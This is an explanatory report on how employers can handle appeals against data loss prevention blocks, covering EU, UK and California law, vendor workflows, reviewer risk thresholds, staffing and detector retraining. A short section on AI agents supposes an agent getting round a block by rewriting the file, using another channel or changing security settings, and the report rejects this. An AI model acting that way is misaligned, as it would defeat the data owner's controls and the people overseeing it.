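In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, but the article was still unchanged a year later. In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objected that, under the proposal, a company could justify automation as necessary for a contract merely because it had designed its service that way. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), which campaigns against weakening the GDPR.

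The national governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, seem to have dropped the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that an early compromise text deleted it. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) says the governments agreed their position on 21 October. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Digital Rulebook* (2026), lists several GDPR amendments in that position but none to Article 22. The European Parliament could still reopen the question. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explained that negotiations can't begin until Parliament has agreed its own position.

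A proposed change to the rules on access requests may matter more to employees. The Commission's version treated requests as abusive if people made them "for purposes other than the protection of their data", which could cover an employee gathering evidence for a dismissal claim. The June draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) instead requires the organisation to demonstrate an abusive intention. It gives the example of a person who offers to withdraw a request in return for some benefit.

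### The AI Act and monitoring at work

The EU's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. The list includes AI intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or to make decisions about their promotion, dismissal and terms of work. A product that scores employees on their blocked transfers probably falls within this category, but a classifier that looks for confidential prices probably doesn't, because it evaluates files. A simple pattern for matching card numbers wouldn't normally count as AI under the Act.

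The word "intended" refers mainly to the purpose the provider states. But an employer can't rely on that stated purpose if it puts an ordinary file classifier to a new use, such as ranking staff. The Act can treat a company that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one as the system's provider, which brings much heavier duties.

Under the EU AI Act, employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 also entitles people to an explanation of decisions based on the output of most Annex III systems, if a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The employer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

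Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't, because it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. If a manager suspends an employee after reading a risk score, the employee could use Article 86 even if the manager considered the case carefully. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't include a right to have the decision reviewed.

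The EU adopted the AI part of the Omnibus on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. This postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* reported that both the Parliament and the Council had supported the new date in the spring. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

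The date when Article 86 takes effect is less certain. It belongs to a different chapter from the postponed duties, so a lawyer could argue that it has applied since August 2026. But the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed. An employer that already scores its staff would be prudent to prepare explanations now.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

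The EU's Platform Work Directive has the most detailed review procedure of these laws. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, such as delivery riders and drivers, whether they are employees or self-employed. Member states must put it into national law by 2 December 2026.

Under the directive, a person, not software, must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person with the training and authority to discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a specific written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it, or offer compensation if correction is no longer possible.

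The analyst works in an ordinary purchasing department and has none of these rights. A courier might have them if a platform suspended their account because its software detected the courier copying customers' addresses. The suspension would be serious enough for these rights to apply, though the block on copying probably would not be.

### Britain and California

Britain originally had the same Article 22 as the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK's version of the GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. The new articles generally permit significant decisions made only by software if there are safeguards, whereas the EU's Article 22 generally forbids them, with listed exceptions. The UK keeps tighter limits for decisions involving sensitive data such as health records.

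The new Article 22A, *Automated processing and significant decisions*, still uses the test of a legal or similarly significant effect. It treats a decision as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement". If a decision meets both tests, the employer must tell the person about it and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Most DLP blocks will not meet the significance test under this article either.

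The same Act created a complaint procedure that applies whether or not a decision counts as significant. Since June 2026, organisations have had to make it easy for people to complain about breaches of data protection law. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, look into it without undue delay and tell the person the outcome. An analyst could use this procedure to challenge an inaccurate log entry or excessive monitoring, but not to argue that the supplier should get the file.

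California's privacy regulator has written more precise rules, which cover employees as well as customers. Businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. At work, those decisions include hiring, allocating work, setting pay, promotion, demotion, suspension and dismissal, but the rules do not list blocking an upload.

The rules apply where technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A security manager who suspends everyone above 50 points without reading the cases would not count as involved.

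A business covered by the rules must notify people before using the technology, explain its logic and the result on request, and usually let them opt out. It need not offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The explanation can leave out trade secrets and details that would weaken the company's security. Businesses must also assess the risks of using automated processing to infer an employee's reliability or behaviour from systematic observation, as many insider-risk products do.

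### Rules on monitoring staff

These laws mostly concern the decision made after monitoring. Workplace law can restrict the monitoring itself, however small the effect of any one block.

In Germany, section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer with a works council, which the staff elect, to get the council's agreement before introducing technology "designed to monitor" employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court interprets this to include technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A DLP product that logs blocks by employee name would normally qualify. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. The council can go to court to stop an employer that goes ahead without its agreement or a committee decision.

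The council can use that power to obtain the rights that Article 22 leaves out. An agreement could set a deadline for reviewing blocks, limit who reads the log and forbid managers from counting released files against anyone. But many smaller firms have no works council, so their employees don't get this protection.

The ICO's 2023 guidance on monitoring workers instead focuses on whether the employer can justify the monitoring. The employer should have a clear purpose, choose the least intrusive means, and tell workers in plain terms what it monitors and why. It must assess the impact in advance if the monitoring is likely to create a high risk for workers, and should normally ask for their views. Scanning outgoing files for price lists is easier to justify than recording everything an employee types. The guidance doesn't give workers a right to appeal against a block, but an employer that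 can't say what its DLP software records about them will have trouble following it.

### A model from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, the source of the platform appeals discussed earlier, sets out what a notice and a complaint procedure should contain. It doesn't bind an employer that blocks files on its own network. Under Article 17, a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content must send a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement covers:

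- what the service restricted and, where relevant, for how long
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision
- whether software detected the content or made the decision
- the legal ground or contract term, and why the content breaches it
- how the user can challenge the decision

Most of this applies here with little change, except for facts that would reveal an investigation. For the analyst, the equivalent of the contract term is clause 4 of the data policy.

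Article 20 requires all but the smallest online platforms to accept free electronic complaints for at least six months after a decision. Platforms must reverse the decision without undue delay if a complaint shows that it was wrong. Qualified staff must supervise the process, so a platform can't leave complaints entirely to software. An employer could adopt the rule on staff unchanged. Six months is a sensible period for challenging a log entry, but an upload that the supplier needs today requires a much faster process.

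| Rule | Trigger | Duty | Likely application to a DLP block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The employer holds personal data about someone | Provide a copy and basic information on request | Applies to logs that identify the sender |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Meet an exception; explain the logic; usually allow human intervention and a challenge | Usually not for one block; possible for automated discipline, pay cuts or risk scores |
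| AI Act, Article 86 | Significant decision based on a listed high-risk system | Explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unlikely for a file classifier; likely for staff scoring, with main high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Automated management of people working through a labour platform | Human decisions on suspension and dismissal; written reasons; review reply within two weeks | Doesn't cover the analyst; may cover a courier suspended after a block |
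| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Inform the person; allow comments, human intervention and a challenge | Usually not for one block; possible for its consequences |
| UK complaint procedure | Complaint about a breach of data protection law | Acknowledge within 30 days, investigate and report the outcome | Covers the log and the monitoring, not whether to release the file |
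| California's rules on automated decisions | Technology replaces human judgment in listed decisions, including pay and dismissal | Notice, explanation, and an opt-out or qualifying human appeal | Doesn't cover one block; may cover automated suspension |
| German Works Constitution Act, section 87 | Technology can monitor employees, and a works council exists | Reach agreement with the council before use | Normally applies to the whole DLP system |
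| ICO guidance on monitoring workers | A UK employer monitors its workers | Justify and explain the monitoring; assess high risks in advance | Applies to the scanning and logging; creates no appeal |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 17 and 20 | A hosting service restricts content; a user of an online platform complains | Specific reasons; complaints supervised by qualified staff | Doesn't bind the employer; useful as a model |

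## How should an appeal work, step by step?

The law rarely gives an employee a way to challenge a single block, so the employer has to design one. DLP products offer several ways to release blocked content, and a company can combine them. *DLP Workflows for Outgoing Emails*, from the security vendor Check Point, describes how an administrator decides for each policy whether senders can release a blocked email themselves, must ask their manager or must ask an administrator. Other products include a button for reporting a false positive, and a company can also refer the question to the data owner.

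### Overrides

An override is the fastest route, but it isn't an appeal, because only the sender reconsiders the block. Safetica, another vendor, recommends overrides for companies that trust staff to use them only for legitimate reasons. Microsoft considers them most useful while a company is introducing a policy, since the justifications help administrators adjust it. The preset reasons in its email product include "Recipient Entitled" and "Manager Approved". Its sample log entry reads "My manager approved sharing of this content" but includes no evidence that anyone asked the manager.

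An override can also release more than the sender intended. If an email matches several of Microsoft's rules and the most restrictive one allows overrides, overriding that rule also overrides the others. An employee could override a rule about prices without knowing that a second rule had matched bank details on another sheet, because the policy tip shows only the price rule.

A company can limit the damage by restricting where overrides work. In an example from Microsoft's *Configure policy tips for DLP policies*, employees can override a block to share a file of customer data with colleagues, but not with anyone outside the company. Under a similar rule for prices, the procurement analyst could not override the block, because the supplier's portal is outside the company.

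### Where false-positive reports go

People who use or manage the "report" button often can't find out what it does. In *Overrides and false positives in DLP policy end user experience*, an administrator posting as mikerowlandlondon (2018) asked "where the dickens does that report button end up?" He had expected a screen where a security administrator could read the report and dismiss it or allow the sharing. Another administrator in the thread got an email alert for each report but knew of no way to reclassify the file.

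Users repeatedly asked similar questions on Microsoft's forums. In *What happens when a Policy Tip in Microsoft Data Loss Prevention*, maxdj2k was writing documentation about policy tips, clicked the button and saw nothing happen. In *DLP overrides, reports and justification*, Kwan got a thank-you message and asked whether anyone would receive an email. Kwan knew of only one place to check, a report that could take up to 24 hours to show new entries.

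In *Is there some way to resolve a DLP false positive*, Anthony-123 (2024) describes a notice that an engineering drawing shared outside the company contained a credit card number. Staff inspected the whole drawing and found none, but Anthony-123 wrote that a report "doesn't go to anyone in our organization". The only reply suggested allowing overrides.

These are a few complaints about one vendor, so they can't show how common the problem is. Microsoft has since dealt with part of it. Its *MC946947* (2024) announced a preview of notification emails in which an employee who reports a false positive must give a justification, and the software then notifies an administrator. The preview covers files in SharePoint and OneDrive, not uploads from a computer.

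In another product, a truthful answer can leave the employee worse off. After a block, Palo Alto Networks' software can ask the employee on Slack whether the file contains sensitive data. An employee who answers yes can request a temporary exemption. If the employee answers no, the software records a false positive but keeps blocking the file, and it doesn't ask again when the employee retries, according to *Respond to Blocked Traffic Using Enterprise DLP End User Alerting*. So an employee with a harmless file can request an exemption in this way only by saying that the file is sensitive.

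ManageEngine's *How to raise false positives to access critical enterprise data?* describes the opposite arrangement, in which marking a block as a false positive gives the user access to the file. ManageEngine also counts a sensitive file sent for business reasons as a false positive, which treats two of the four faults as one.

Some reports go to the vendor instead. Palo Alto Networks' *Report a False Positive Detection* explains how administrators can submit incorrect matches to help the vendor improve its detectors. Each report includes snippets of the matched text, which the vendor can access for up to 90 days. Reporting a blocked price schedule could therefore send some of the prices outside the user's organization, and it wouldn't release the file.

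An employer can avoid most of this confusion by opening an appeal for every report, with a case number, a named recipient and a deadline.

### Who should decide?

Check Point's *Manager Approval DLP Workflow* argues that manager approval speeds up decisions, makes accountability clearer and takes routine requests away from the security team. A manager usually knows why an employee is sending a file, but may share the employee's deadline and have no authority over the data. For example, an engineer's manager can confirm that the engineer wants a salary table, but the personnel department decides who may have it.

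Approval routes can also fail unnoticed until a message gets stuck. BenBrazil78 (2024), in *Forward the message for approval to specific approvers not working*, traced one failure in Microsoft's product to a retention setting for messages awaiting approval. A company should test the route with a harmless file before relying on it.

Security staff can see which rules matched and can change them, but they rarely know what a supply contract allows. Skyhigh Security's *End User Remediation* says that administrators often lack the context to resolve an incident and have to contact the user. Requests can also go unanswered. Palo Alto Networks' *Review an End User Coaching Exemption* lists three responses to a request: approve, deny and "No Change", which is the default. If nobody opens a request, the sender stays blocked, just as if it had been denied.

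Chico State's *Microsoft Purview*, a help page from a California university, describes a better security review. Staff log the report, keep the content, examine the match and its context, and tell the user whether the alert was valid or the rule needs changing, though the page sets no deadline for that reply.

The data owner is usually the best person to judge a benign positive. In the analyst's case, the purchasing department would suffer from both a leak and a late order, so it has reason to weigh both. Some owners have less reason to care about delays. The personnel department, for example, would suffer from a leak of salary data but might not care if the sales team lost a customer because of a delay.

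The speeds in the table are estimates based on who has to act, not measurements.

| Route | Speed | Who bears the risk | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override with justification | Seconds | The sender takes the blame; the data owner suffers the leak | Nobody checks the reason |
| False-positive report | Sometimes immediate; sometimes no release at all | The sender, whose work waits | Nobody reads it, or it improves the detector without releasing the file |
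| Manager approval | Minutes to days | The manager takes the blame; the data owner suffers the leak | The manager lacks authority, is away or wants the work finished |
| Security review | Hours to days | The security team takes the blame for leaks; the sender bears the delay | Reviewers don't know the contract and refuse to be safe |
| Data-owner decision | Minutes if someone is on duty; otherwise days | The owner suffers the leak and sometimes the delay | Nobody knows who owns the data, or the owner overlooks a legal restriction |

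An employer can combine several of these routes without sending every appeal through all of them. Overrides suit data that would do little harm if it leaked. For other data, security staff can run the appeals process and settle obvious detection errors, while data owners decide who may receive their data.

### Keeping the evidence

Suppose the software blocks the analyst's upload at 10:02. It should save the rule, the classifier's version, the score, the destination, the time and a hash of the file, which will reveal any later edit. It should also keep one encrypted copy of the file that only the people handling the appeal can open.

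That copy may not exist unless someone arranged beforehand to save it. On computers, Microsoft's product saves the original file only if the company has set up storage and selected the type of activity involved. If an administrator has selected printing but not copying to a network share, the software keeps only the files that people tried to print.

Reviewers should open the stored copy through a link rather than receive it by email. Microsoft's incident emails can include the blocked item and the matched text, which would put the price schedule in every recipient's mailbox, but an administrator can leave both out. Microsoft keeps alerts for 30 days in its DLP dashboard and incidents for six months in Defender, its broader security console. If an employee disputed a log entry after eight months, the evidence would be available only if the company had saved it elsewhere.

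### Making and sorting the request

The analyst requests a review at 10:05. The form should ask only for facts about the transfer. Someone else should diagnose the block, since few employees know whether the classifier or the rule caused it. Four short fields are enough: who created the information, who will receive it, why they need it, and what permits the transfer.

Some products leave little room or time for this. Nightfall AI's *Temporary Exception Requests* gives a limit of 300 characters, and the Windows prompt closes after 15 seconds if the employee doesn't interact with it. The button reads "Submit & Proceed", although submitting a justification doesn't release the file. The analyst's request could still fit:

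> The supplier set these prices and needs the corrected schedule for an open order. Section 9 of the supply agreement lets us send them back to the supplier. The schedule would go to the supplier's customer portal.

Someone on the security team then sorts the request by which of the four faults it involves. Requests about a misread file go to the classifier's administrator, those about a badly written rule go to the policy's owner, and those about an expired secret or a benign positive go to the data owner.

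Releasing the file and repairing the fault should be separate jobs. A security reviewer who recognises a public brochure can release it immediately, while the administrator may need weeks to build a better classifier. Whoever sorts the appeals can also send one to the wrong person, so the recipient needs a way to pass it on. ServiceNow's *Report or respond to DLP incidents* includes an option to report that an incident has the wrong owner and suggest another.

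The analyst's case goes to the purchasing department at 10:10. The analyst works there, so the reviewer should be someone who has authority over supplier prices but isn't responsible for the late order.

### Deciding on a written record

The reviewer opens the case at 10:20 and completes the statement of reasons before looking at the classifier's score, because people tend to follow a result already on the screen. The software has compared the file with the supplier's original and found no differences. The reviewer confirms that the supplier controls the portal, finds the open order and reads section 9 of the contract. At 10:26 the reviewer writes: "Release. The supplier set these prices, and section 9 permits their return to correct an order."

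If a fact is missing, the reviewer should ask for it and record the answer. A phone call to the colleague who manages the contract is good evidence if the reviewer records the colleague's name and what they confirmed. A note with only the words "Approved by phone" would not help anyone checking the decision later.

### When the risk is low enough

A reviewer can rarely be certain that a transfer is permitted, so the company needs to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Let p be the chance that the transfer is prohibited, L the loss if the reviewer wrongly releases it, and D the cost of keeping a legitimate transfer blocked. Releasing the file has an expected cost of pL. Keeping it blocked has an expected cost of (1 − p)D. Release is the cheaper choice when

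pL < (1 − p)D

which is the same as

p < D / (L + D)

If a delay costs $500 and a leak would cost $50,000, the reviewer should release the file only if the probability of a leak is below about 1%. If a leak would cost $2,000, the limit is 20%. A reviewer who requires near-certainty in both cases will keep many low-risk files blocked even though the delay costs more than the expected loss from releasing them.

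The classifier's score of 0.91 is about the type of content, not whether the transfer is allowed, so it can't serve as p. A better estimate starts from the invented company with 200,000 transfers a day, whose software wrongly blocks 1,998 of them and rightly blocks 180. Suppose senders appeal 25% of the wrong blocks and 5% of the right ones. That gives about 500 appeals for legitimate transfers and nine for prohibited ones, so p is about 1.8% before anyone opens a file.

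At that level, the company could release every appealed file in the $2,000 category without reading it. People trying to leak data might then appeal more often, but if nothing else changed, p would stay below 20% until people appealed about 69% of the correct blocks. For $50,000 data, 1.8% is too high, so a reviewer has to find more evidence.

Suppose the reviewer checks the file's origin, the recipient and the contract, and that 90% of legitimate transfers pass but only 10% of prohibited ones do. Among the appeals that pass, the chance that a transfer is prohibited is

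0.9 / (0.9 + 449.6) ≈ 0.2%

The 0.9 is 10% of the nine prohibited transfers, and the 449.6 is 90% of the legitimate ones. Since 0.2% is below the 1% limit, the reviewer should release the file. Releasing about 450 legitimate files a day would still mean releasing nearly one prohibited file a day.

People can't tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk by instinct, so the company should use the formula to choose the checks for each category of data, then give reviewers the list. It can measure how well the checks work by trying them on past transfers where it knows the right answer.

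The cost D also depends on the alternatives. If the supplier's approved shared folder would work as well, refusing the portal might cost only $50, and the limit for $50,000 data falls to 0.1%. Suppose the analyst's supplier accepts order corrections only through the portal, so D remains $500. The formula doesn't apply where a law or contract forbids a transfer outright, because the data owner has no authority to waive that restriction to avoid a delay.

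### Releasing one file

A release should cover this file, sent by this person to this recipient, for a set time. Tying the release to the file's hash prevents someone from adding a rival's quote after the reviewer approves the schedule. The reviewer also has to deal with every rule that matched, or the second attempt may be blocked too.

Products differ in how narrow an exception they allow. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Set Up Enterprise DLP End User Alerting with Cortex XSOAR*, an exemption for a specific file lasts 12 hours by default. Approval in Nightfall AI's product is much broader, because it covers a policy on a particular device. If the analyst had an exception to the pricing policy on their laptop, they might be able to upload other suppliers' prices too. Zscaler's *Beyond Alert Fatigue* describes an option to release a quarantined email to only some of its recipients.

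Zscaler, which sells software to automate this work, also says traditional exceptions tend to last too long because the administrator who changes the policy relies on a calendar reminder to undo the change. In *Purview DLP Exception Management*, a 2024 forum thread, a Microsoft customer asked for exceptions that would open when needed and then close. Someone replied that this would probably require custom scripts and complicate security operations, and suggested an override that notifies the manager and the security team. If the software can't make a narrow exception, an authorised colleague can send the approved copy instead.

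The analyst's release lasts two hours. The notice, sent at 10:27, gives the reason and the expiry time, and the upload goes through at 10:31. The system links the decision to the original block, so the log no longer shows an unexplained attempt to send confidential prices.

### Refusals and second looks

Suppose the analyst had added a column with a rival supplier's price quote. The reviewer would refuse the release and write, "Column F contains another supplier's price. Remove it and submit the new version." When refusing a release, the reviewer should state the fact behind the decision and, where possible, what would change it.

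Some refusals will be wrong. With the checks in the earlier calculation, about 50 legitimate transfers and eight prohibited ones fail each day. For $50,000 data, the reviewer is right to keep them all blocked on that evidence, because about 14% are prohibited. But most of the refused transfers are legitimate, and their senders may have evidence that the reviewer couldn't find, such as a contract.

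If the sender asks for a second review, a different person with authority over the data should therefore do it. That person should read the evidence and reach a view before seeing the first decision. If half of the 58 refused senders ask, and each review takes 12 minutes, the company needs about six more hours of work a day.

One independent second review after a refusal is more useful than a long chain of approvals. ServiceNow's *Create Approval Rules* lets a company send a request through three levels of managers. Each level adds a delay and another chance of refusal, and a senior manager may know less about the supply contract than the first reviewer.

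### Protecting people who appeal

Employees won't appeal if they think it will count against them. In Nightfall AI's product, a submitted justification appears in the record of an "exfiltration violation". In Microsoft's, a high-severity DLP alert can lead to a separate insider-risk alert with its own score for the employee. If a reviewer later reverses the block, someone has to make sure the risk score changes too, or the analyst could win the appeal and still appear to be a security risk.

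Losing an appeal shouldn't lead to discipline either, because an employee can honestly but mistakenly believe that a contract allows a transfer. When the administrator who answered mikerowlandlondon found an explanation unacceptable, they raised it with the employee or the employee's line manager. That may be reasonable if the explanation was invented, but employees who expect it after any failed appeal may stop explaining themselves.

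The reviewer also shouldn't see the analyst's risk level or history by default. If a company shares its insider-risk data with Defender, staff can see a summary there of up to 120 days of a user's activity. None of that helps a purchasing reviewer decide whether section 9 covers the schedule. If the reviewer finds signs of deliberate theft, such as a forged approval, they should pass the evidence to an investigator. The protection is for people who appeal in good faith, so evidence of a lie should be kept even when someone appeals.

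### Urgent transfers

Some appeals can't wait for the full review. If a factory will stop at noon without the corrected order, D might be $20,000 instead of $500. With L at $50,000, the limit rises from 1% to about 29%, so a reviewer can release the file after a much shorter check.

That gives people a reason to exaggerate the urgency. The sender should have to cite something the reviewer can confirm, such as the order number and delivery time. A data owner's deputy on duty then checks the sender's identity, the destination and the most sensitive part of the file, and aims to decide within 15 minutes. If possible, the company should release the file through a shared folder so that it can withdraw access later. Check Point's product can also resend a blocked email with encryption, but encryption won't help if the recipient shouldn't have the file.

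A different reviewer completes the full record by the end of the next working day. They can't undo the release, but they can correct the log, tell the deputy about a mistake and ask the recipient to delete the file. A company should exclude data from this kind of release if releasing it wrongly would do unacceptable harm. If a leaked merger memo would cost $5 million, avoiding a $20,000 delay justifies release only when the chance of a leak is below 0.4%.

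### How many reviewers?

The invented company gets about 509 appeals a day. At six minutes each, they take about 51 hours to review. A reviewer who spends 6.5 hours a day on appeals can handle 65, so the company needs eight reviewers. The table shows how the number of reviewers changes.

| Situation | Appeals a day | Hours of review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original example | 509 | 51 | 8 |
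| Each appeal takes 12 minutes | 509 | 102 | 16 |
| Senders appeal half of the wrong blocks | 1,008 | 101 | 16 |
| Wrong blocks fall by half | 259 | 26 | 4 |
| Wrong blocks fall by 90% | 59 | 6 | 1 |
| The detector is perfect, but the rule blocks every sensitive file | 960 | 96 | 15 |

The last row applies the same appeal rates to the earlier example of 3,800 legitimate transfers and 200 prohibited ones. A company with that rule would need more reviewers than one with a narrower rule and an imperfect detector.

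Reducing wrong blocks by 90% removes the need for seven reviewers but makes each decision harder. Nine of every 59 appeals would then involve prohibited transfers, instead of nine of every 509, so p starts at about 15%. A transfer that passes the same checks still has a 2% chance of being prohibited, above the 1% limit for $50,000 data. The remaining reviewer would need better checks, which may take longer than six minutes.

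A team of eight reviewers also has almost no spare capacity. If one is ill, the other seven can handle 455 appeals that day, and 54 wait until the next. ServiceNow's *Create response due date rules* describes how to set due dates for DLP incidents, but the company still needs enough reviewers to meet them.

A short deadline makes the busiest hour matter more than the daily total. Suppose A appeals arrive steadily in that hour, the queue is empty at the start, and each reviewer handles ten an hour. To answer every appeal within T hours, the team must finish all A of them in 1 + T hours, so

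reviewers needed = A / [10(1 + T)]

If 150 appeals arrive in the busiest hour, the company would need eight reviewers working at once to meet a one-hour deadline, ten to meet a 30-minute deadline, and twelve to meet a 15-minute deadline. It would need somewhat more in practice because real appeals arrive in bunches. Twelve reviewers would have 78 hours available for 51 hours of ordinary appeals, and they could use the rest for second looks and for completing the records of urgent releases.

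The company could get eight reviewers' worth of time without hiring a separate team if 30 people in purchasing, sales and other departments each spent under two hours a day on appeals about data they already know. They would need a rota so that the company doesn't go back to waiting for whoever is free.

### When the sender is an AI agent

An AI agent, software that uses a language model to carry out tasks, can also trigger a block. Help Net Security's *Bedrock Data enhances AI agent governance with intent-aware DLP* cites a 2026 survey by the accounting firm EY of executives at large American companies. Among those whose companies use such agents, 85% said some of their systems act without real-time human involvement. The vendor Bedrock Data sells a product that infers the business purpose of an agent's task and compares it with what the agent does. The inferred purpose may help a reviewer,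 but someone still has to confirm it.

A named person must take responsibility for the appeal. This is normally the employee who assigned the task or, if the agent runs on a schedule, the manager in charge of it. The agent can fill in the file name, destination and order number, but the person has to confirm the purpose and answer the reviewer's questions. If nobody will do this, the file should stay blocked.

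After a block, the agent should stop that transfer and wait. It shouldn't rewrite the file, try another channel or change a security setting to get around the block. If a reviewer releases the transfer, that permission should cover one task and expire when the task ends, because the same agent may work for another employee an hour later. The company also needs to limit how many appeals an agent can prepare, since 1,000 six-minute reviews would add 100 hours of work a day.

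## What can an organisation learn from its appeals?

The procurement analyst's release covered one file for two hours. Next month's price schedule will have a different hash, and the software will probably block it again unless someone changes a rule or a detector.

### Ways to change the system

The right change depends on which fault caused the block.

| Change | When it suits | What can go wrong |
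|---|---|---|
| Exception for a person, site or file | A legitimate transfer of sensitive data | It stays open after the contract ends |
| Rule edit | A rule that covers too much | It lets other data out by the same route |
| New threshold | Many misread files that score just above the old one | The detector misses sensitive files with similar scores |
| Rebuilt classifier | Many misread files of one kind | The new model misreads files that the old one got right |
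| Stored feedback | Repeated mistakes in similar text | One wrong report affects many later files |

An exemption for the supplier's portal is enough for the analyst. A rule edit can be just as narrow. According to Cloudflare's *Data Loss Prevention*, a log of changes to its product, a rule against Social Security numbers could once trigger when an employee opened a web page containing sample numbers. Since September 2025, administrators have been able to limit such a rule to data that employees send. Patterns are also easy to edit. For example, if a phone-number detector matches every email because the company's own number is in the signature, Microsoft suggests excluding that number.

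Other fixes leave some leaks undetected. In July 2026 Cloudflare stopped flagging source code inside chat messages and documents, which had been a common cause of false positives. Its source-code detector now checks only whole code files of at least 500 characters, so it won't flag an employee who pastes secret code into a chat.

### How Cloudflare stores feedback

In 2025 Cloudflare announced AI context analysis, which adjusts the results of pattern detectors. Weaver, Shen and Johnson describe it in *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis*. If a company's order numbers have nine digits, like American Social Security numbers, a pattern detector could mistake one for the other in "Please quote order 123-45-6789 when you reply."

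1. The software masks the number, leaving only the text around it.
2. A language model converts that text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for texts with similar meanings.
3. The software searches the company's earlier matches for the closest embeddings.
4. If administrators reported those matches as false positives, the software lowers its confidence in the new match. If they reported them as true positives, it raises its confidence.
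5. The match counts only if the final confidence reaches the level the company chose: low, medium or high.

Reporting this order number as a false positive would therefore also make "Your purchase reference is 987-65-4321" less likely to match, even though the two sentences share almost no words.

Cloudflare's *Logging options* explains how an administrator makes a report. The administrator decrypts a log entry with the company's private key and sees the masked match with 75 bytes of text on each side, or roughly a dozen words. That is often enough to recognise an order number, but it doesn't show who should receive the file.

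The software groups similar embeddings and counts the matches and reports for each group. At launch it deleted embeddings that had not been used for 60 days. Cloudflare's *DLP settings* now gives a limit of six months, so the software may have deleted a correction to an annual report by the following year. Weaver and colleagues say the method worked well on Cloudflare's own employee traffic, but they give no error rates. It typically delayed a matching request by 400 milliseconds and supported only English. They expected to extend it to email by the end of 2025, but the August 2026 version of the settings page still lists it for web traffic only.

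Cloudflare also acknowledged in its 2025 announcement that users had "no visibility" into how their past reports affected decisions. That has changed only in part. Cloudflare's *Test scan* describes a tool, released in August 2026, that lets an administrator upload a file and see the confidence level, the text around each match, and the nearby keywords that raised or lowered confidence. But the tool sends files straight to the scanner, while context analysis works only on traffic through Cloudflare's gateway, so the test probably leaves out the effect of past reports. Context analysis results appear in the logs, but Cloudflare's documentation describes no way to see which earlier reports changed a score.

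A wrong report can affect how the software treats other messages. If an administrator reports a benign positive as a false positive, such as confidential customer numbers sent to the right customer, this lowers the software's confidence that similar text is confidential, whoever the recipient is.

### Rebuilding and testing at Microsoft

Microsoft's custom classifiers can't learn from one correction like this, because the "Not a match" button doesn't retrain them. A company can add examples and restart training before it publishes a classifier, but afterwards it has to train a replacement. For that, people must choose examples of the category and another 150 to 1,500 from outside it, according to Microsoft's *Create a custom trainable classifier*.

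Granted appeals can supply some of the outside examples. Microsoft's *Use trainable classifiers for complex content* recommends including documents that the old classifier wrongly matched. Only misread files belong among these examples, so reviewers have another reason to record which fault they found. If 40 of a month's granted appeals involve misread files, they provide about a quarter of the minimum, and the company has to find the rest elsewhere.

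A company should test the replacement before using it. Microsoft's *Classifier Simulation Mode (Health Monitoring)* (2025) announced a way to run a custom classifier on a company's real data before publishing it, without changing how the software labels anything. After several delays, Microsoft scheduled the preview for mid-October 2026 and the general release for late November. The analyst's employer may not be able to use it, because Microsoft also calls patterns "classifiers" and the notice mentions only custom pattern types. Microsoft's roadmap entry likewise describes the problem as inefficient patterns and overly broad logic. The existing test for custom pattern types accepts one file at a time.

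Microsoft also plans to monitor classifiers after publication and may automatically disable inefficient ones. A disabled classifier causes no wrong blocks and therefore no appeals, so a sudden fall in appeals could mean the classifier is off.

An older feature simulates a whole policy. Microsoft's *Learn about data loss prevention simulation mode* advises copying a policy that produces too many false positives, editing the copy and running it without enforcement for up to 15 days. On computers, the simulation checks only new activity, so it could easily miss a supplier upload that happens once a month. To choose between the two versions, someone has to read a sample of the files that only one of them matched, because fewer matches could mean fewer mistakes or more missed leaks.

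### How fixing known errors can cost accuracy

Antivirus companies met this problem years ago. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (Raff, Filar and Holt, 2020) describes software that detects malicious macros, which are small programs inside Office files. The software kept flagging 58 harmless files, most of them from two financial tools that businesses depended on. A threshold high enough to clear them all would have cleared almost everything else too. Exempting the files by hash didn't help either, because a file's hash changed every time someone saved it.

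The researchers instead corrected the model after each mistake, making the smallest change to its weights that would put the file clearly on the right side:

w_new = w + [(1 − y·z) / |x|²] · y · x

Here w is the list of weights, x lists the file's features, z is the file's current weighted sum, and y is −1 for a harmless file.

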